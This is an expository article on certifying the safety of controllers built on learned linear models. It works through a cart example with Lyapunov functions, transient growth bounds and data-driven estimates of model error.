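# Lyapunov and linear-systems bounds for controllers whose model is wrong

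## What the check must show

A controller is a rule that takes the measured condition of a machine and returns the next command, such as how hard to push or which way to steer. Engineers usually design the rule using a model, a set of equations for how the machine responds, and they often fit that model to recorded data. The fitted model never matches the machine exactly, so the controller runs a machine somewhat different from the one it was designed for. Given a limit on the model's error, linear systems analysis and Lyapunov's stability theory bound the conditions the real machine can reach. Engineers can use that bound as a safety check before deployment or at every step of operation.

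Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the theory in 1892 for differential equations. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) explains that its strength is establishing stability without solving the equations. *Control System Analysis and Design Via the “Second Method” of Lyapunov* (Kalman and Bertram, 1960) applied it to control systems, with a companion paper for systems that move in discrete steps. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the last ten years of work that combines it with models learned from data.

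### A cart and its controller

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that fixes its future motion once the future inputs and disturbances are given. For a cart on a straight track the state has two entries, the position x1 and the velocity x2. The input u is what the controller gets to choose, here a force. Time runs in steps, and x+ stands for the state one step later. A linear system then obeys

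x+ = Ax + Bu + w

where the matrix A describes how the present state carries over, B describes how the input acts, and w is the disturbance, an outside push on the state at each step. Nobody knows A and B exactly. The engineer has a learned model, the matrices A-hat and B-hat, and for the cart it amounts to two lines:

x1+ = x1 + x2

x2+ = x2 + u

At each step, position changes by the velocity and velocity changes by the force. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) uses the same two equations as a first test case, a unit mass under a force. In matrix form, A-hat = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and B-hat = [0; 1].

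Feedback means that the input depends on the state. The cart's controller is u = Kx with K = [-0.25, -1], or written out, u = -0.25 x1 - x2. It cancels the whole present velocity and adds a pull toward the centre equal to a quarter of the distance. The system together with its controller is the closed loop, and for the learned model it is x+ = Mx, with

M = A-hat + B-hat K = [[1, 1], [-0.25, 0]].

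An equilibrium is a state that the loop stays in when nothing disturbs it. Here it is the origin, where the cart is at rest in the middle of the track. The safety limit is |x1| ≤ 1. The errors in A-hat and B-hat have sizes of at most eps_A = 0.02 and eps_B = 0.02, and the disturbance has length at most w-bar = 0.01. The size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In practice, both error bounds come from the same data as the model.

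### Returning to the centre

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines an equilibrium at the origin as stable if, for every radius, there is a second radius such that any motion starting within the second radius of the origin stays within the first. The origin is asymptotically stable if, in addition, motions that start close enough converge to it. For a linear loop x+ = Mx, the origin is asymptotically stable from every starting state exactly when all eigenvalues of M have magnitude below 1. The cart's eigenvalues solve λ² - λ + 0.25 = 0, so both equal 0.5, and the learned cart returns to the centre from any starting state.

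That settles the matter for a matrix someone can write down. The matrix of the real loop is not of that kind, so the engineer needs a proof that will survive small changes to M, and a Lyapunov function supplies one. It is a continuous function V of the state that is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, and never rises from one step to the next:

V(x+) ≤ V(x).

If such a function exists, the origin is stable. If V strictly decreases at every state other than the origin, the origin is asymptotically stable. The usual example is the physical energy of a system with friction, although V need not be an energy.

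Distance from the origin is not a Lyapunov function for the cart. From position 0.5 and velocity 0.5, the learned loop moves to position 1 and velocity -0.125, so the distance rises from 0.71 to 1.01 even though the loop is stable. A function that works has to weigh position, velocity and their product together, as V(x) = x'Px does for a suitable symmetric matrix P. Finding a Lyapunov function is hard in general, but for linear systems, as Kellett notes, it is essentially algebra. P solves a matrix equation called the Lyapunov equation.

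The set of states with V(x) ≤ c, for a chosen c, is a level set of V. With V = x'Px and two state variables, it is an ellipse and its interior. If the state is in this set now, then V(x+) ≤ V(x) ≤ c, so the next state is in the set too. The same argument applies at every later step, so the state never leaves, and the set is called invariant. This requires that V not rise from any state in the set, which for a general system limits how large c can be. A linear loop with a quadratic V has no such limit, because doubling the state multiplies both V(x) and V(x+) by four, so a V that falls near the origin falls everywhere.

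### Staying inside the limit

A stable loop can still violate a limit before it settles. If the learned cart starts at position 0.9 with velocity 0.5, its next positions are 1.4, 1.175, 0.825 and 0.531. It eventually settles at the centre, but the first two of those positions are past the end of the permitted track. A loop can also stay within its limits without converging. With the controller off, a cart at rest at 0.5 stays there forever, well inside the limit. That loop is not stable either, since a stray velocity of 0.01 would carry the cart past the limit after 51 steps. Schoellig and colleagues therefore distinguish stability, which concerns convergence toward an equilibrium, from safety, which concerns whether the state and the input respect their limits at all times.

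No controller could have kept the first of those carts within the limit. The force changes the velocity first and the position only one step later, so a cart at position 0.9 with velocity 0.5 will be at 1.4 on the next step, whatever u is. A check that tests only whether |x1| is at most 1 would have passed the cart at 0.9, even though it was certain to exceed the limit one step later.

Looking one step ahead does not fix this in general. The example puts no limit on the force, but suppose the motor could change the velocity by at most 0.1 per step. A cart moving at 0.5 would then cover 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5 units before it stopped. At position -0.4, it could not avoid reaching 1.1, even though the breach would still be five steps away.

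An invariant set that lies wholly within the limits does solve this problem. If the cart starts in such a set, it never leaves, so it never breaks the limits. The set needs no separate velocity limit, because it must already exclude states like (0.9, 0.5). Level sets of a Lyapunov function are ready-made candidates, which is the main reason stability theory is useful for safety. However, the set has to be invariant for the real cart, and every statement about motion so far has concerned the learned model.

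### Model error as a push on the state

Write D_A for A minus A-hat and D_B for B minus B-hat. Substituting these and u = Kx into the true system gives

x+ = (A-hat + D_A)x + (B-hat + D_B)Kx + w

and collecting the known terms and the unknown ones gives

x+ = (A-hat + B-hat K)x + (D_A + D_B K)x + w = (M + E)x + w.

The matrix E = D_A + D_B K is the closed-loop error. The real loop is therefore the learned loop Mx with two unknown pushes added, Ex from the model's error and w from outside. Because sizes add at most, and multiply at most, the size of E cannot exceed

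epsilon = eps_A + eps_B |K|.

For the cart |K| = √(0.25² + 1²) = 1.031, so epsilon = 0.02 + 0.02 × 1.031 = 0.0406.

The bound on w is the same for every state, while the bound on Ex is 0.0406 times the length of the state. The bound on Ex is therefore about four times w-bar when the state has length 1, equals w-bar at a length of about 0.25, and vanishes at the origin. A bounded w cannot make a stable linear loop unstable. It can only hold the state away from the origin, as when a constant push of 0.01 on the velocity holds the learned cart at 0.04. The error E is more dangerous because its push can grow with the state and amplify the motion that produced it.

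Many treatments do not separate the model error, D_A x + D_B u, from the disturbance w. Schoellig and colleagues describe the common alternative, which combines all three terms into one disturbance and handles it with a predictive controller, which re-plans a short stretch of future motion at each step. This allows the use of any method built for bounded disturbances. But the combined disturbance has a fixed bound only while the state and input stay inside known sets, so the controller has to keep them there. A fixed bound also ignores the fact that the model error shrinks near the origin.

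Suppose, for example, that the track bows slightly, so that an off-centre cart is pushed outward with a force of 0.02 per unit of position, and that the motor delivers 98% of the commanded force. Then A = [[1, 1], [0.02, 1]] and B = [0; 0.98], both within the stated bounds, and E = [[0, 0], [0.025, 0.02]], of size 0.032. The real loop's larger eigenvalue is 0.63, compared with 0.5 in the model, so the cart still returns to the centre, but eventually more slowly than the model predicts. This cart is one of infinitely many that the bounds permit.

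E contains K, so it depends on the controller as well as the model. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) combines the two model errors in the same way in its condition for stability. The effect of an error in B is proportional to the control input. On the learned model, the more aggressive gain K = [-1, -2] brings the cart to rest at the centre in two steps from any starting state, since M² = 0. But it also raises |K| to 2.236, which increases epsilon by about 60%, to 0.0647, with the same data and the same model, so anyone who changes the controller has to compute the error bound again.

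How much model error matters depends on the system. In Recht's simulations of the cart's equations, ten samples with little noise were enough to estimate the matrices to three digits, and a controller designed as if the estimate were exact was nearly optimal. In his second example, three heat sources warm one another, and each would also heat up by 1% per step on its own. If the fitted model multiplies a source's temperature deviation by 0.99 per step instead of the true 1.01, the source appears to cool itself, and a design that penalises cooling heavily will use little of it. Without cooling, the real source's deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 in a hundred steps. Controllers designed on the fitted model alone often failed to stabilise this system. Recht also remarks that such controllers seem to work quite well in industrial practice, and he calls it an open problem to find reasonable conditions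 under which they are sure to stabilise. Without such conditions, someone has to check the particular loop.

### The form of a certificate

The result of a successful check is a certificate, and its logical form is an implication:

If the errors in A-hat and B-hat are at most eps_A and eps_B, and the disturbance is at most w-bar at every step, then every motion that starts in the set S stays in S, and S lies inside the safety limits.

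The order of the quantifiers matters. The engineer must choose one set S in advance, and that same set must be invariant for every system within the error bounds and every sequence of disturbances, including the worst. Such a set is called robustly invariant. A test run covers only one system and one sequence of disturbances, so it cannot show that a set is robustly invariant.

Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove a worst-case guarantee of this kind by optimising over the loop's responses rather than computing an invariant set. From a fixed starting state, their controller keeps the state and the input within their limits at every step, for every disturbance and model error within given bounds. They also observe that no safety guarantee is possible without some prior knowledge of the dynamics. If the engineer did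 not know even the sign of B, for instance, the first corrective push might drive the cart outward.

So a certificate guarantees nothing when its "if" part is false. A cart with a worn bearing, whose A has drifted 0.05 from the estimate, may still be safe, but the certificate is not evidence that it is. And if eps_A and eps_B hold with 95% probability, the certificate can't guarantee its conclusion with more than 95% probability.

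Some methods require only that the limits hold with a chosen probability, and others only cap the expected total of violations. The 2018 paper sets aside the probability requirement because it is generally difficult to enforce directly over an unlimited run.

An engineer who wants the worst-case form collects its ingredients in this order:

1. The learned model and a controller designed on it, which together give M.
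2. A Lyapunov function for M, with the factor by which it is sure to shrink at each step.
3. The bounds eps_A, eps_B and w-bar, and from them epsilon for this particular K.
4. A proof that M + E is stable for every E of size up to epsilon.
5. A bound on the state under the disturbance, which supplies S, and a comparison of S with the limits.

The 2017 paper first learns a coarse model, then bounds the model's error, and finally designs a single controller that works for every system within that bound. Because epsilon depends on K, a designer who already knows eps_B can avoid large gains where they would make epsilon too large. The order in the list above suits the common case where a controller already exists and someone must decide whether to switch it on. If item 4 or item 5 fails, the choices are to redesign the controller, gather more data, or add a safety filter, which is a run-time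 check that changes any action it cannot certify.

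## Bounding the motion that the model predicts

Suppose for now that the learned model is exact and nothing disturbs the cart. The loop is then x+ = Mx, and a start at x_0 leads after k steps to x_k = M^k x_0. Schoellig and colleagues begin with this error-free case too, and add uncertainty afterwards. The aim is a bound of the form

|x_k| ≤ C r^k |x_0|, with r below 1,

that holds for every starting state and every k. Such a bound is an envelope: the state may wander underneath it but never above it.

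### What the eigenvalues leave out

Both of the cart's eigenvalues are 0.5, but some states grow by 43% in one step because the size |M| is 1.425. The start at position 0.5 and velocity 0.5, which moved away from the origin earlier, is close to the direction that grows most. This growth is possible because M is not normal, meaning that M'M differs from MM', where the prime denotes the transpose. If M were normal, we could take C = 1 and r = 0.5, and the state would halve at every step.

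For this matrix the powers have a simple formula:

M^k = 0.5^k [[1 + k, 2k], [-k/2, 1 - k]].

The factor 0.5^k is the decay that the eigenvalues predict. The entries of the bracket grow linearly with k because the eigenvalue is repeated and M has only one independent eigenvector. The decay eventually outweighs this growth. The sizes of the first four powers are 1.43, 1.30, 0.95 and 0.63, so it takes three steps to guarantee that the state is closer to the origin than where it started, for every starting point.

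This temporary growth in a stable loop is called transient growth. *Peak Effects in Stable Linear Difference Equations* (2018) conjectures that, among stable scalar linear difference equations, those with equal roots (repeated eigenvalues) produce the largest deviations. The cart's position obeys such an equation, since each new position equals the previous position minus a quarter of the position before that.

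The size of M measures growth over only one step. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) therefore distinguishes one-step growth, delayed growth and long-run stability. For example, the matrix [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.9]] has eigenvalues of 0.9 and a size of 1.53, but its powers grow until the ninth, which has size 3.91.

*Time Scale Separation and Hierarchical Control with the Koopman Operator* (2025) repeats a warning by Trefethen and Embree that a large transient can make a stable system as unusable in practice as an unstable one. *Input-Side Variance Suppression under Non-Normal Transient Amplification in Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this point to learned controllers and measures the danger by the largest |M^k| over all k. *Scalable Pseudospectral Analysis via Low-Rank Approximations of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also links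 large transients to a distance from instability much smaller than the eigenvalues suggest, which is a problem when M is slightly wrong.

### The best constant for a given rate

How large must C be if we insist on a particular rate? Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, answer this by definition:

tau(M, rho) = the supremum over k ≥ 0 of |M^k| / rho^k.

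The constant tau(M, rho) is the smallest number for which |M^k| ≤ tau(M, rho) rho^k at every k. It is at least 1 because M^0 is the identity. It is finite whenever rho exceeds the spectral radius, the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues of M. It falls as rho rises and reaches 1 once rho is at least |M|.

For the cart, tau is 5.06 at a rate of 0.6, 2.78 at 0.7, 2.03 at 0.8 and 1.60 at 0.9. It is infinite at 0.5, the rate of the cart's eigenvalues, because |M^k| / 0.5^k grows roughly like 2.5k, so no envelope can decay at that rate.

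So a faster rate requires a larger constant, and the best compromise depends on how the bound is used. Mania and colleagues bound the extra cost of a controller designed as if its model were exact, and their bound contains the factor tau² / (1 - rho²), evaluated on the optimal loop. If the cart's M were that loop, the factor would be 40 at a rate of 0.6, 15 at 0.7, 11 at 0.8 and 14 at 0.9.

When M has a full set of eigenvectors, a quicker bound uses the spectral radius as its rate. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) takes C to be the condition number of the matrix of eigenvectors, which is the ratio between the most and the least that this matrix stretches a vector. With a condition number of 1,000 and a spectral radius of 0.99, the bound allows a transient window of about 700 steps. The cart's M has too few eigenvectors for this bound.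 If we change the gain slightly to K = [-0.24, -1], the eigenvalues separate to 0.6 and 0.4, and the bound applies with a constant of 12.5.

The Kreiss constant also bounds the peak of |M^k| from both sides. *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (Mitchell, 2019) gives the theorem that the peak is at least the constant and at most e times n times the constant, where n is the number of state variables. The cart's Kreiss constant is about 1.025, so the peak is between 1.025 and 5.57. The true peak is 1.425. Mitchell's algorithms compute the constant to any accuracy, but the basic versions need computation that grows as n^6. Feedback can reduce the constant significantly, as *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019) demonstrates, so the growth of |M^k| is not a fixed property of the machine either.

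For a small known matrix, it is easier to compute the powers directly. Since |M^3| is below 1 for the cart, the first few powers bound all the later ones. But powers of M describe only the learned loop. Once an error or an outside push enters at every step, the state is no longer M^k x_0. It then helps to measure length so that multiplying by M always shrinks the state, because an engineer can compare that shrinkage with the error or push at each step.

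### The Lyapunov equation

A quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = x'Px provides this length. P must be symmetric and positive definite, which means that x'Px is positive for every nonzero x. In one step of the learned loop, V changes by

V(Mx) - V(x) = x'(M'PM - P)x.

The engineer chooses a positive definite matrix Q and requires this change to equal -x'Qx for every x. The result is the discrete Lyapunov equation, also called the Stein equation:

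M'PM - P = -Q.

For any positive definite Q, the discrete Lyapunov equation has a positive definite solution P if and only if M is stable, meaning that all eigenvalues of M have magnitude below 1.

Suppose first that a positive definite P solves the equation. Let v be an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ, and let v* be its conjugate transpose, since both may be complex. Multiplying the equation by v* on the left and v on the right gives

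(|λ|² - 1) v*Pv = -v*Qv.

The right side is negative and v*Pv is positive, so |λ| is below 1. This holds for every eigenvalue.

Now suppose that M is stable, and define P by the series

P = Q + M'QM + (M')²QM² + ...

The powers of a stable matrix eventually shrink geometrically, so the series converges. Multiplying it by M' on the left and M on the right gives the same series without its first term, Q, so M'PM = P - Q, as required. P is positive definite because Q is positive definite and the other terms are positive semidefinite. The solution is unique because the difference D between any two solutions satisfies D = M'DM, and hence D = (M')^k D M^k for every k. The right side tends to zero as k grows, so D = 0.

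*Lecture 13 Linear quadratic Lyapunov theory* (2019) shows that a linear system is stable if and only if some quadratic Lyapunov function proves it. An engineer can therefore search only quadratic functions without missing any stable linear loop.

V(x_0) is, from the series, the sum of x_k'Qx_k over the whole future motion. When Q is the identity matrix I, this is the sum of the squared distances from the origin, which is 3.08 for the motion starting at (0.5, 0.5).

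For the cart with Q = I, write P = [[a, b], [b, c]]. The matrix equation becomes three ordinary ones:

-b/2 + c/16 = -1

a = 5b/4

c = a + 1

Their solution is

P = (1/27) [[85, 68], [68, 112]],

with eigenvalues λ_min = 1.080 and λ_max = 6.216.

### From P to an envelope

With Q = I, the Lyapunov equation gives V(x+) = V(x) - |x|². Every state satisfies λ_min |x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ λ_max |x|². The upper half of this means that |x|² is at least V(x)/λ_max, and therefore

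V(x+) ≤ (1 - 1/λ_max) V(x).

The P-norm of a state is the square root of V(x). At each step it shrinks at least by the decay factor

r = sqrt(1 - 1/λ_max).

After k steps, V(x_k) ≤ r^(2k) V(x_0). Replacing V(x_k) by its lower bound and V(x_0) by its upper bound, then taking square roots, gives the envelope:

|x_k| ≤ sqrt(λ_max/λ_min) r^k |x_0|.

For the cart r = 0.916 and the leading constant is 2.40.

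One can also see this as a change of coordinates to z = P^(1/2) x, where ordinary length equals the P-norm and the loop's matrix is P^(1/2) M P^(-1/2). The lecture shows that this matrix, multiplied by its transpose, gives I - P^(-1), so its size is exactly r. *Data-driven optimal control via linear programming* (2023) proves that the transformed matrix has size below 1 whenever P and P - M'PM are both positive definite, even if P does not solve the equation.

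For example, the cart might start at the unit vector (0.634, 0.773), which is an eigenvector of P for λ_max. One step takes the state to (1.407, -0.159). Its ordinary distance from the origin grows from 1 to 1.416, but its P-norm falls from 2.493 to 2.284, a factor of 0.916.

### How loose the envelope is

The table compares the envelope with |M^k|, the largest true growth over all starting states, and with the naive prediction from the eigenvalues. All values are multiples of the starting distance.

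| Step k | Eigenvalues alone, 0.5^k | True worst case | Envelope, Q = I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.024 | 1.00 |

The naive prediction is too low at every step, so it can't serve as a safety bound. The envelope is safe but increasingly loose, and by step 10 it is 41 times the true value.

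Only a little of that comes from the constant, 2.40, which allows for a start in the direction where P is largest and a later state in the direction where P is smallest. At a rate of 0.916 the best possible constant, tau, is 1.56, so converting between the two lengths makes the constant about 1.5 times larger than it needs to be.

The rest comes from the rate. The envelope applies a factor of 0.916 at every step, which is exact for the worst single step, but the cart can't repeat that step. From the worst direction, the P-norm is multiplied by 0.916, 0.784, 0.690 and 0.640 over the first four steps, because the motion turns the state toward directions where the loop contracts faster.

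### Choosing Q

Doubling Q doubles P but doesn't change r or the leading constant, so only the ratios between Q's entries affect the bound. According to the lecture, the choice Q = I in its proof for nonlinear systems is arbitrary, and other choices can give better estimates.

*Details and Proofs for* (2019), a supplement on digital control systems with uncertain timing, proves that a quadratic Lyapunov function can certify a decay factor as close to the spectral radius as one likes. The method is to pick a target factor g between the spectral radius of M and 1, then solve the Lyapunov equation for M/g, which is still stable. With the identity on the right-hand side, the solution satisfies M'PM = g²(P - I), so applying M multiplies the P-norm by slightly less than g. This is equivalent to choosing Q = (1 - g²)P + g²I in the Lyapunov equation for M.

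| Choice for the cart | Decay factor r | Leading constant | Bound after 1 step | Bound after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q = I | 0.916 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| Target 0.8 | 0.776 | 3.78 | 2.94 | 0.30 |
| Target 0.7 | 0.692 | 5.66 | 3.92 | 0.14 |
| Target 0.6 | 0.599 | 11.6 | 6.97 | 0.069 |

A target of 0.6 tightens the ten-step bound by a factor of 14, but it more than triples the bound on the first step, where the cart is farthest out. All four envelopes are valid, so someone who only wants to bound the learned motion can take the smallest at each step. But a safety certificate must get its invariant set from a single P. A large leading constant means a long, thin ellipse, which may fit badly inside the limits.

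The target must be strictly greater than the spectral radius. *Online Linear Quadratic Control* (2018) uses the same rescaling to show that every stable controller has an envelope, with the condition number of P^(1/2) as its constant. However, its proof sets the target equal to the spectral radius. For the cart, that target would be 0.5, and M/0.5 is not stable, so no suitable P exists. The result still holds with a slightly larger target.

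The cart's certificate will use Q = I. The decay rate it guarantees is slow, but its P is simple and its constant is the smallest in the table.

### Computing P and checking it

The Lyapunov equation is linear in the entries of P, so it can be solved as an ordinary system of linear equations. A symmetric P has n(n + 1)/2 unknown entries, which is 3 for the cart and 5,050 for a system with a hundred state variables. Solving for them this way takes work that grows as n⁶. Standard solvers first rotate the coordinates so that M becomes triangular (the Schur form), then find the unknowns in sequence, which takes work that grows only as n³.

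*A CUR Krylov Solver for Large-Scale Linear Matrix Equations* (2025) reports that direct methods of this kind are generally the most efficient for matrices of up to a few thousand dimensions, and that the numerical libraries LAPACK and SLICOT include them. Beyond that size, their n³ running time and n² memory use become prohibitive.

Larger problems need extra structure. Zulfiqar (2026), in *A New Generalized Low-Rank Cholesky Factor ADI Algorithm for Large-Scale Stein Equations*, uses the fact that when Q has low rank, P is often close to a low-rank matrix, which a few columns can represent. This suits model reduction, where such equations often arise, but is less useful for an envelope. If Q = I, every eigenvalue of P is at least 1, so P cannot have low rank. If Q has low rank, λ_min may be nearly zero, which makes the leading constant very large.

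A solver can also return a matrix P that does not prove stability. If M is the single number 2, the equation with Q = 1 becomes 4p - p = -1, and its solution is p = -1/3. The loop doubles its state at every step, but the only sign of instability in the solution is that p is negative. So the engineer always has to check that P is positive definite. The equation has no unique solution when the product of two eigenvalues of M, or the square of one, is exactly 1, and it is sensitive to numerical error when such a product is close to 1.

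Trouble with a stable loop usually comes from an eigenvalue near the unit circle (the complex numbers with magnitude 1). With Q = I, λ_max is at least 1/(1 - rho²), where rho is the spectral radius. This lower bound is about 50 for rho = 0.99 and 500 for rho = 0.999. When rho is this close to 1, small errors in M have a large effect on P.

P can also be badly conditioned, with λ_max far above λ_min, even when the system's eigenvalues are well inside the unit circle. The earlier matrix [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.9]] gives λ_max = 271 and λ_min = 2.9. The resulting decay factor is 0.998, so the bound takes about 376 steps to halve the P-norm, although the true state has shrunk to at most 0.3% of its starting length after 100 steps. A poor choice of units, such as millimetres for position and metres per second for velocity, can cause the same problem. Rescaling the state or choosing another Q may fix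 it.

It's best to treat the solver's output as a candidate and verify it separately, by computing P - M'PM and confirming that both this matrix and P are positive definite by a margin larger than the rounding error. Any P that passes is a valid Lyapunov function, even if the solver was slightly inaccurate. For the cart, a hand calculation gives M'PM = (1/27)[[58, 68], [68, 85]], and subtracting this from P leaves exactly the identity.

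### Models in continuous time

Some models describe motion by a differential equation, dx/dt = Mx, instead of by steps. Stability then requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, and the Lyapunov equation becomes

M'P + PM = -Q.

An integral over time replaces the series for P. With Q = I, V falls at a rate of at least V/λ_max, which gives

|x(t)| ≤ sqrt(λ_max/λ_min) e^(-t/(2λ_max)) |x(0)|.

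A digital controller changes its input only at sampling instants, so the stepwise equation fits it better. But the stepwise bound covers the state only at those instants, so motion between samples needs a separate bound if the machine moves far in one sampling period.

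## Putting a number on the model's error

An envelope for M bounds the real cart only once eps_A, eps_B and w-bar have values. Engineers get those values from experiments on the cart, and every method assumes something about the noise, the form of the system or the experiment.

### Least squares

Each step of an experiment yields one record, made up of the state x, the input u and the next state x+. Least squares chooses A-hat and B-hat to minimise the sum of |x+ - A-hat x - B-hat u|² over all records. Put the state and input of each record in one row of a matrix Z, and the disturbance at that step in the matching row of a matrix W. The error of the estimate, with the errors in A-hat and B-hat transposed and stacked in one matrix, is then

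(Z'Z)^(-1) Z'W.

Z'W measures how much the noise correlates by chance with the states and inputs, and it typically grows like the square root of the number of records N. Z'Z measures how much the experiment moved the system, and it grows like N. The error therefore falls like 1/√N, so halving it takes four times the data. In a direction where the state barely moved, Z'Z is small and its inverse is large, so the estimate in that direction is poor.

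Unlike in ordinary regression, Recht notes, the engineer has to choose inputs that excite every part of the system, and the measurements are correlated over time. The correlation makes proofs harder because each disturbance becomes part of the next state, so Z and W are not independent.

### A bound to plan the experiment with

Dean and colleagues avoid the correlation by discarding most of the data. They start the system at zero, drive it with random inputs for T steps, and keep only the last transition. They do N of these runs, called rollouts, resetting the system each time, which gives N independent records.

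Their Proposition 1.1 assumes Gaussian inputs with standard deviation sigma_u in each coordinate and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma_w. For n state variables, p inputs and a failure probability delta, it requires N ≥ 8(n + p) + 16 log(4/delta). Then, with probability at least 1 - delta, both of these hold:

|B-hat - B| ≤ (16 sigma_w / sigma_u) sqrt((n + 2p) log(36/delta) / N)

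|A-hat - A| ≤ (16 sigma_w / sqrt(λ)) sqrt((n + 2p) log(36/delta) / N)

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of sigma_u² GG' + sigma_w² FF'. The matrix G = [A^(T-1)B, ..., AB, B] maps the inputs to the final state, and F = [A^(T-1), ..., A, I] maps the noise to it. GG' and FF' are controllability Gramians. λ is the variance of the final state in the direction the experiment excites least.

The proof rescales the records so that every direction has unit variance. One result on random matrices shows that the smallest eigenvalue of the rescaled Z'Z is at least N/4. A second result shows that the rescaled Z'W is at most 4 sigma_w sqrt(N) times the dimension and log terms. Dividing the second bound by the first gives the factor 16. Undoing the rescaling divides the result by the standard deviation in the relevant direction, which is sqrt(λ) at worst for A and sigma_u for B.

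The cart example uses delta = 0.05, sigma_w = 0.003 and sigma_u = 1, with two inputs acting on the state used in the regression. The learned model gives GG' = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], whose smallest eigenvalue is 0.382. The formulas as printed give 152 rollouts to reduce the error in B to 0.02 and 397 to do the same for A.

Both counts are too low because the proposition has n + 2p where its proof gives 2n + p, since the rescaled Z has n + p columns and W has n. For the cart, this means 5 instead of 4, which raises the counts to 190 and 497. The printed n + 2p is large enough only when there are at least as many inputs as state variables.

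The indexing is also off by one. The formula uses the Gramian for T inputs, but the estimation procedure regresses x_T on x_(T-1), which only T - 1 inputs have affected. A rollout therefore needs three steps for two inputs to affect the regressor. With T = 2, the regressor is x_1, where only noise has moved the position, because a force takes two steps to reach it. The table gives the corrected requirement for an error of 0.02 in A. B needs 190 rollouts in every row.

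| Inputs acting on the regressed state | Smallest eigenvalue λ | Rollouts needed for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 21 million |
| 2 | 0.382 | 497 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 227 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 160 |

With two inputs, the least excited direction is (0.85, -0.53), in which position and velocity have opposite signs. Random pushes from rest seldom produce such states, since a cart that has moved right is usually still moving right. But the controlled cart passes through such states on its way back to the centre: from rest at position 1, it reaches (0.75, -0.25) after two steps. The experiment is therefore least informative about the return to the centre, which is the motion that matters most, so inputs that push the cart out and then brake it would be better.

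These experiments would not fit on the permitted track either. After three steps, the position has a standard deviation of 2.24, so about two-thirds of rollouts end past the limit. Cutting sigma_u to 0.1 fixes this but raises the number of rollouts needed to about 19,000 for B and 49,000 for A.

Dean and colleagues point out that systems that are easy to estimate can be hard to control. An unstable system is one example, because it amplifies its inputs. A heavily damped system is easy to control but hard to estimate because it barely responds to inputs.

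### Bounds computed from the data

The bound on A contains the true A and B, through λ, so nobody can evaluate it exactly. It is useful for planning. After the experiment, the engineer can use the recorded Z instead. For independent records and Gaussian noise, Dean and colleagues prove that with probability 1 - delta

D'D ≤ C (Z'Z)^(-1), with C = sigma_w² (sqrt(n + p) + sqrt(n) + sqrt(2 log(1/delta)))².

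D is the matrix [A-hat - A, B-hat - B], and the inequality means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. The inputs need not be Gaussian. The bound is correctly infinite in any direction the data leave unexplored.

For the cart, C is 0.00028. If Z'Z is close to its expected value, 497 rollouts give bounds of about 0.0012 on the error in A and 0.0008 on the error in B. The bound guaranteed for A before the experiment was 0.02. The typical true error in A would be about 0.0003. Even 20 rollouts would usually give a bound below 0.01. The rest of the example keeps 0.02 for both matrices, the engineer's target when planning the experiment.

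This form also accounts for direction. The closed-loop error E acts on a state x through the combined vector z = (x, Kx), and the inequality gives |Ex|² ≤ C z'(Z'Z)^(-1)z. With the same 497 rollouts, this limits the size of E to 0.0013, while adding the separate bounds as eps_A + eps_B |K| gives 0.0020. The sum assumes that the worst errors in A and B occur together and reinforce each other, which the data can rule out.

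Both results use only one record from each rollout. To use all the records, Dean and colleagues estimate the error with the bootstrap, which simulates the experiment repeatedly. They treat A-hat and B-hat as the true system, generate a synthetic data set of the same size with fresh inputs and noise, fit new matrices to it, and record how far these are from A-hat and B-hat. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentiles of the distances as eps_A and eps_B.

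They tested it on the three heat sources that Recht also uses, with rollouts of six steps. Across 100 repeated experiments, the bootstrap values were typically about twice the true errors. In further tests on random systems with three and six state variables, the bootstrap values tracked the true errors well, while the theoretical bounds would have been orders of magnitude too large.

The bootstrap's coverage is only approximate, and the paper recommends the proven bounds for mission-critical systems. Every synthetic machine is linear and has the noise that the engineer assumed, so the bootstrap cannot reveal a fault in either assumption. If eps_A and eps_B each hold with probability 95%, the probability that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. Using the 97.5th percentile for each raises that guarantee to 95%.

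### Finding w-bar

The residuals x+ - A-hat x - B-hat u estimate the disturbance, and their spread gives an estimate of sigma_w, which the proposition and the bootstrap both treat as known. *Joint Identification of Linear Dynamics and Noise Covariance via Distributional Estimation* (2026) fits the dynamics and the noise covariance together. For a stable system, the errors in both fall like 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, even when all the data come from one trajectory. Its model has no separate input, so an engineer could apply it to a loop already running with gain K and estimate A + BK directly, but only for that K.

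Knowing the spread of the noise, however, does not bound its size. If the noise is Gaussian with sigma_w = 0.003 in each of the cart's two coordinates, the chance that the noise vector is longer than r in one step is exp(-r²/(2 sigma_w²)). With r set to the assumed bound, w-bar = 0.01, this chance is 0.0039, so the noise exceeds the bound about once in 260 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 98%.

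A small increase in w-bar greatly extends how long the noise is likely to stay within bounds. The chance of staying within bounds is about 95% over 1,000 steps with w-bar = 0.0134, and about 95% over a million steps with w-bar = 0.0174. But no finite w-bar works for an unlimited run, so an error bound that assumes Gaussian noise is, strictly speaking, incompatible with a certificate that holds forever.

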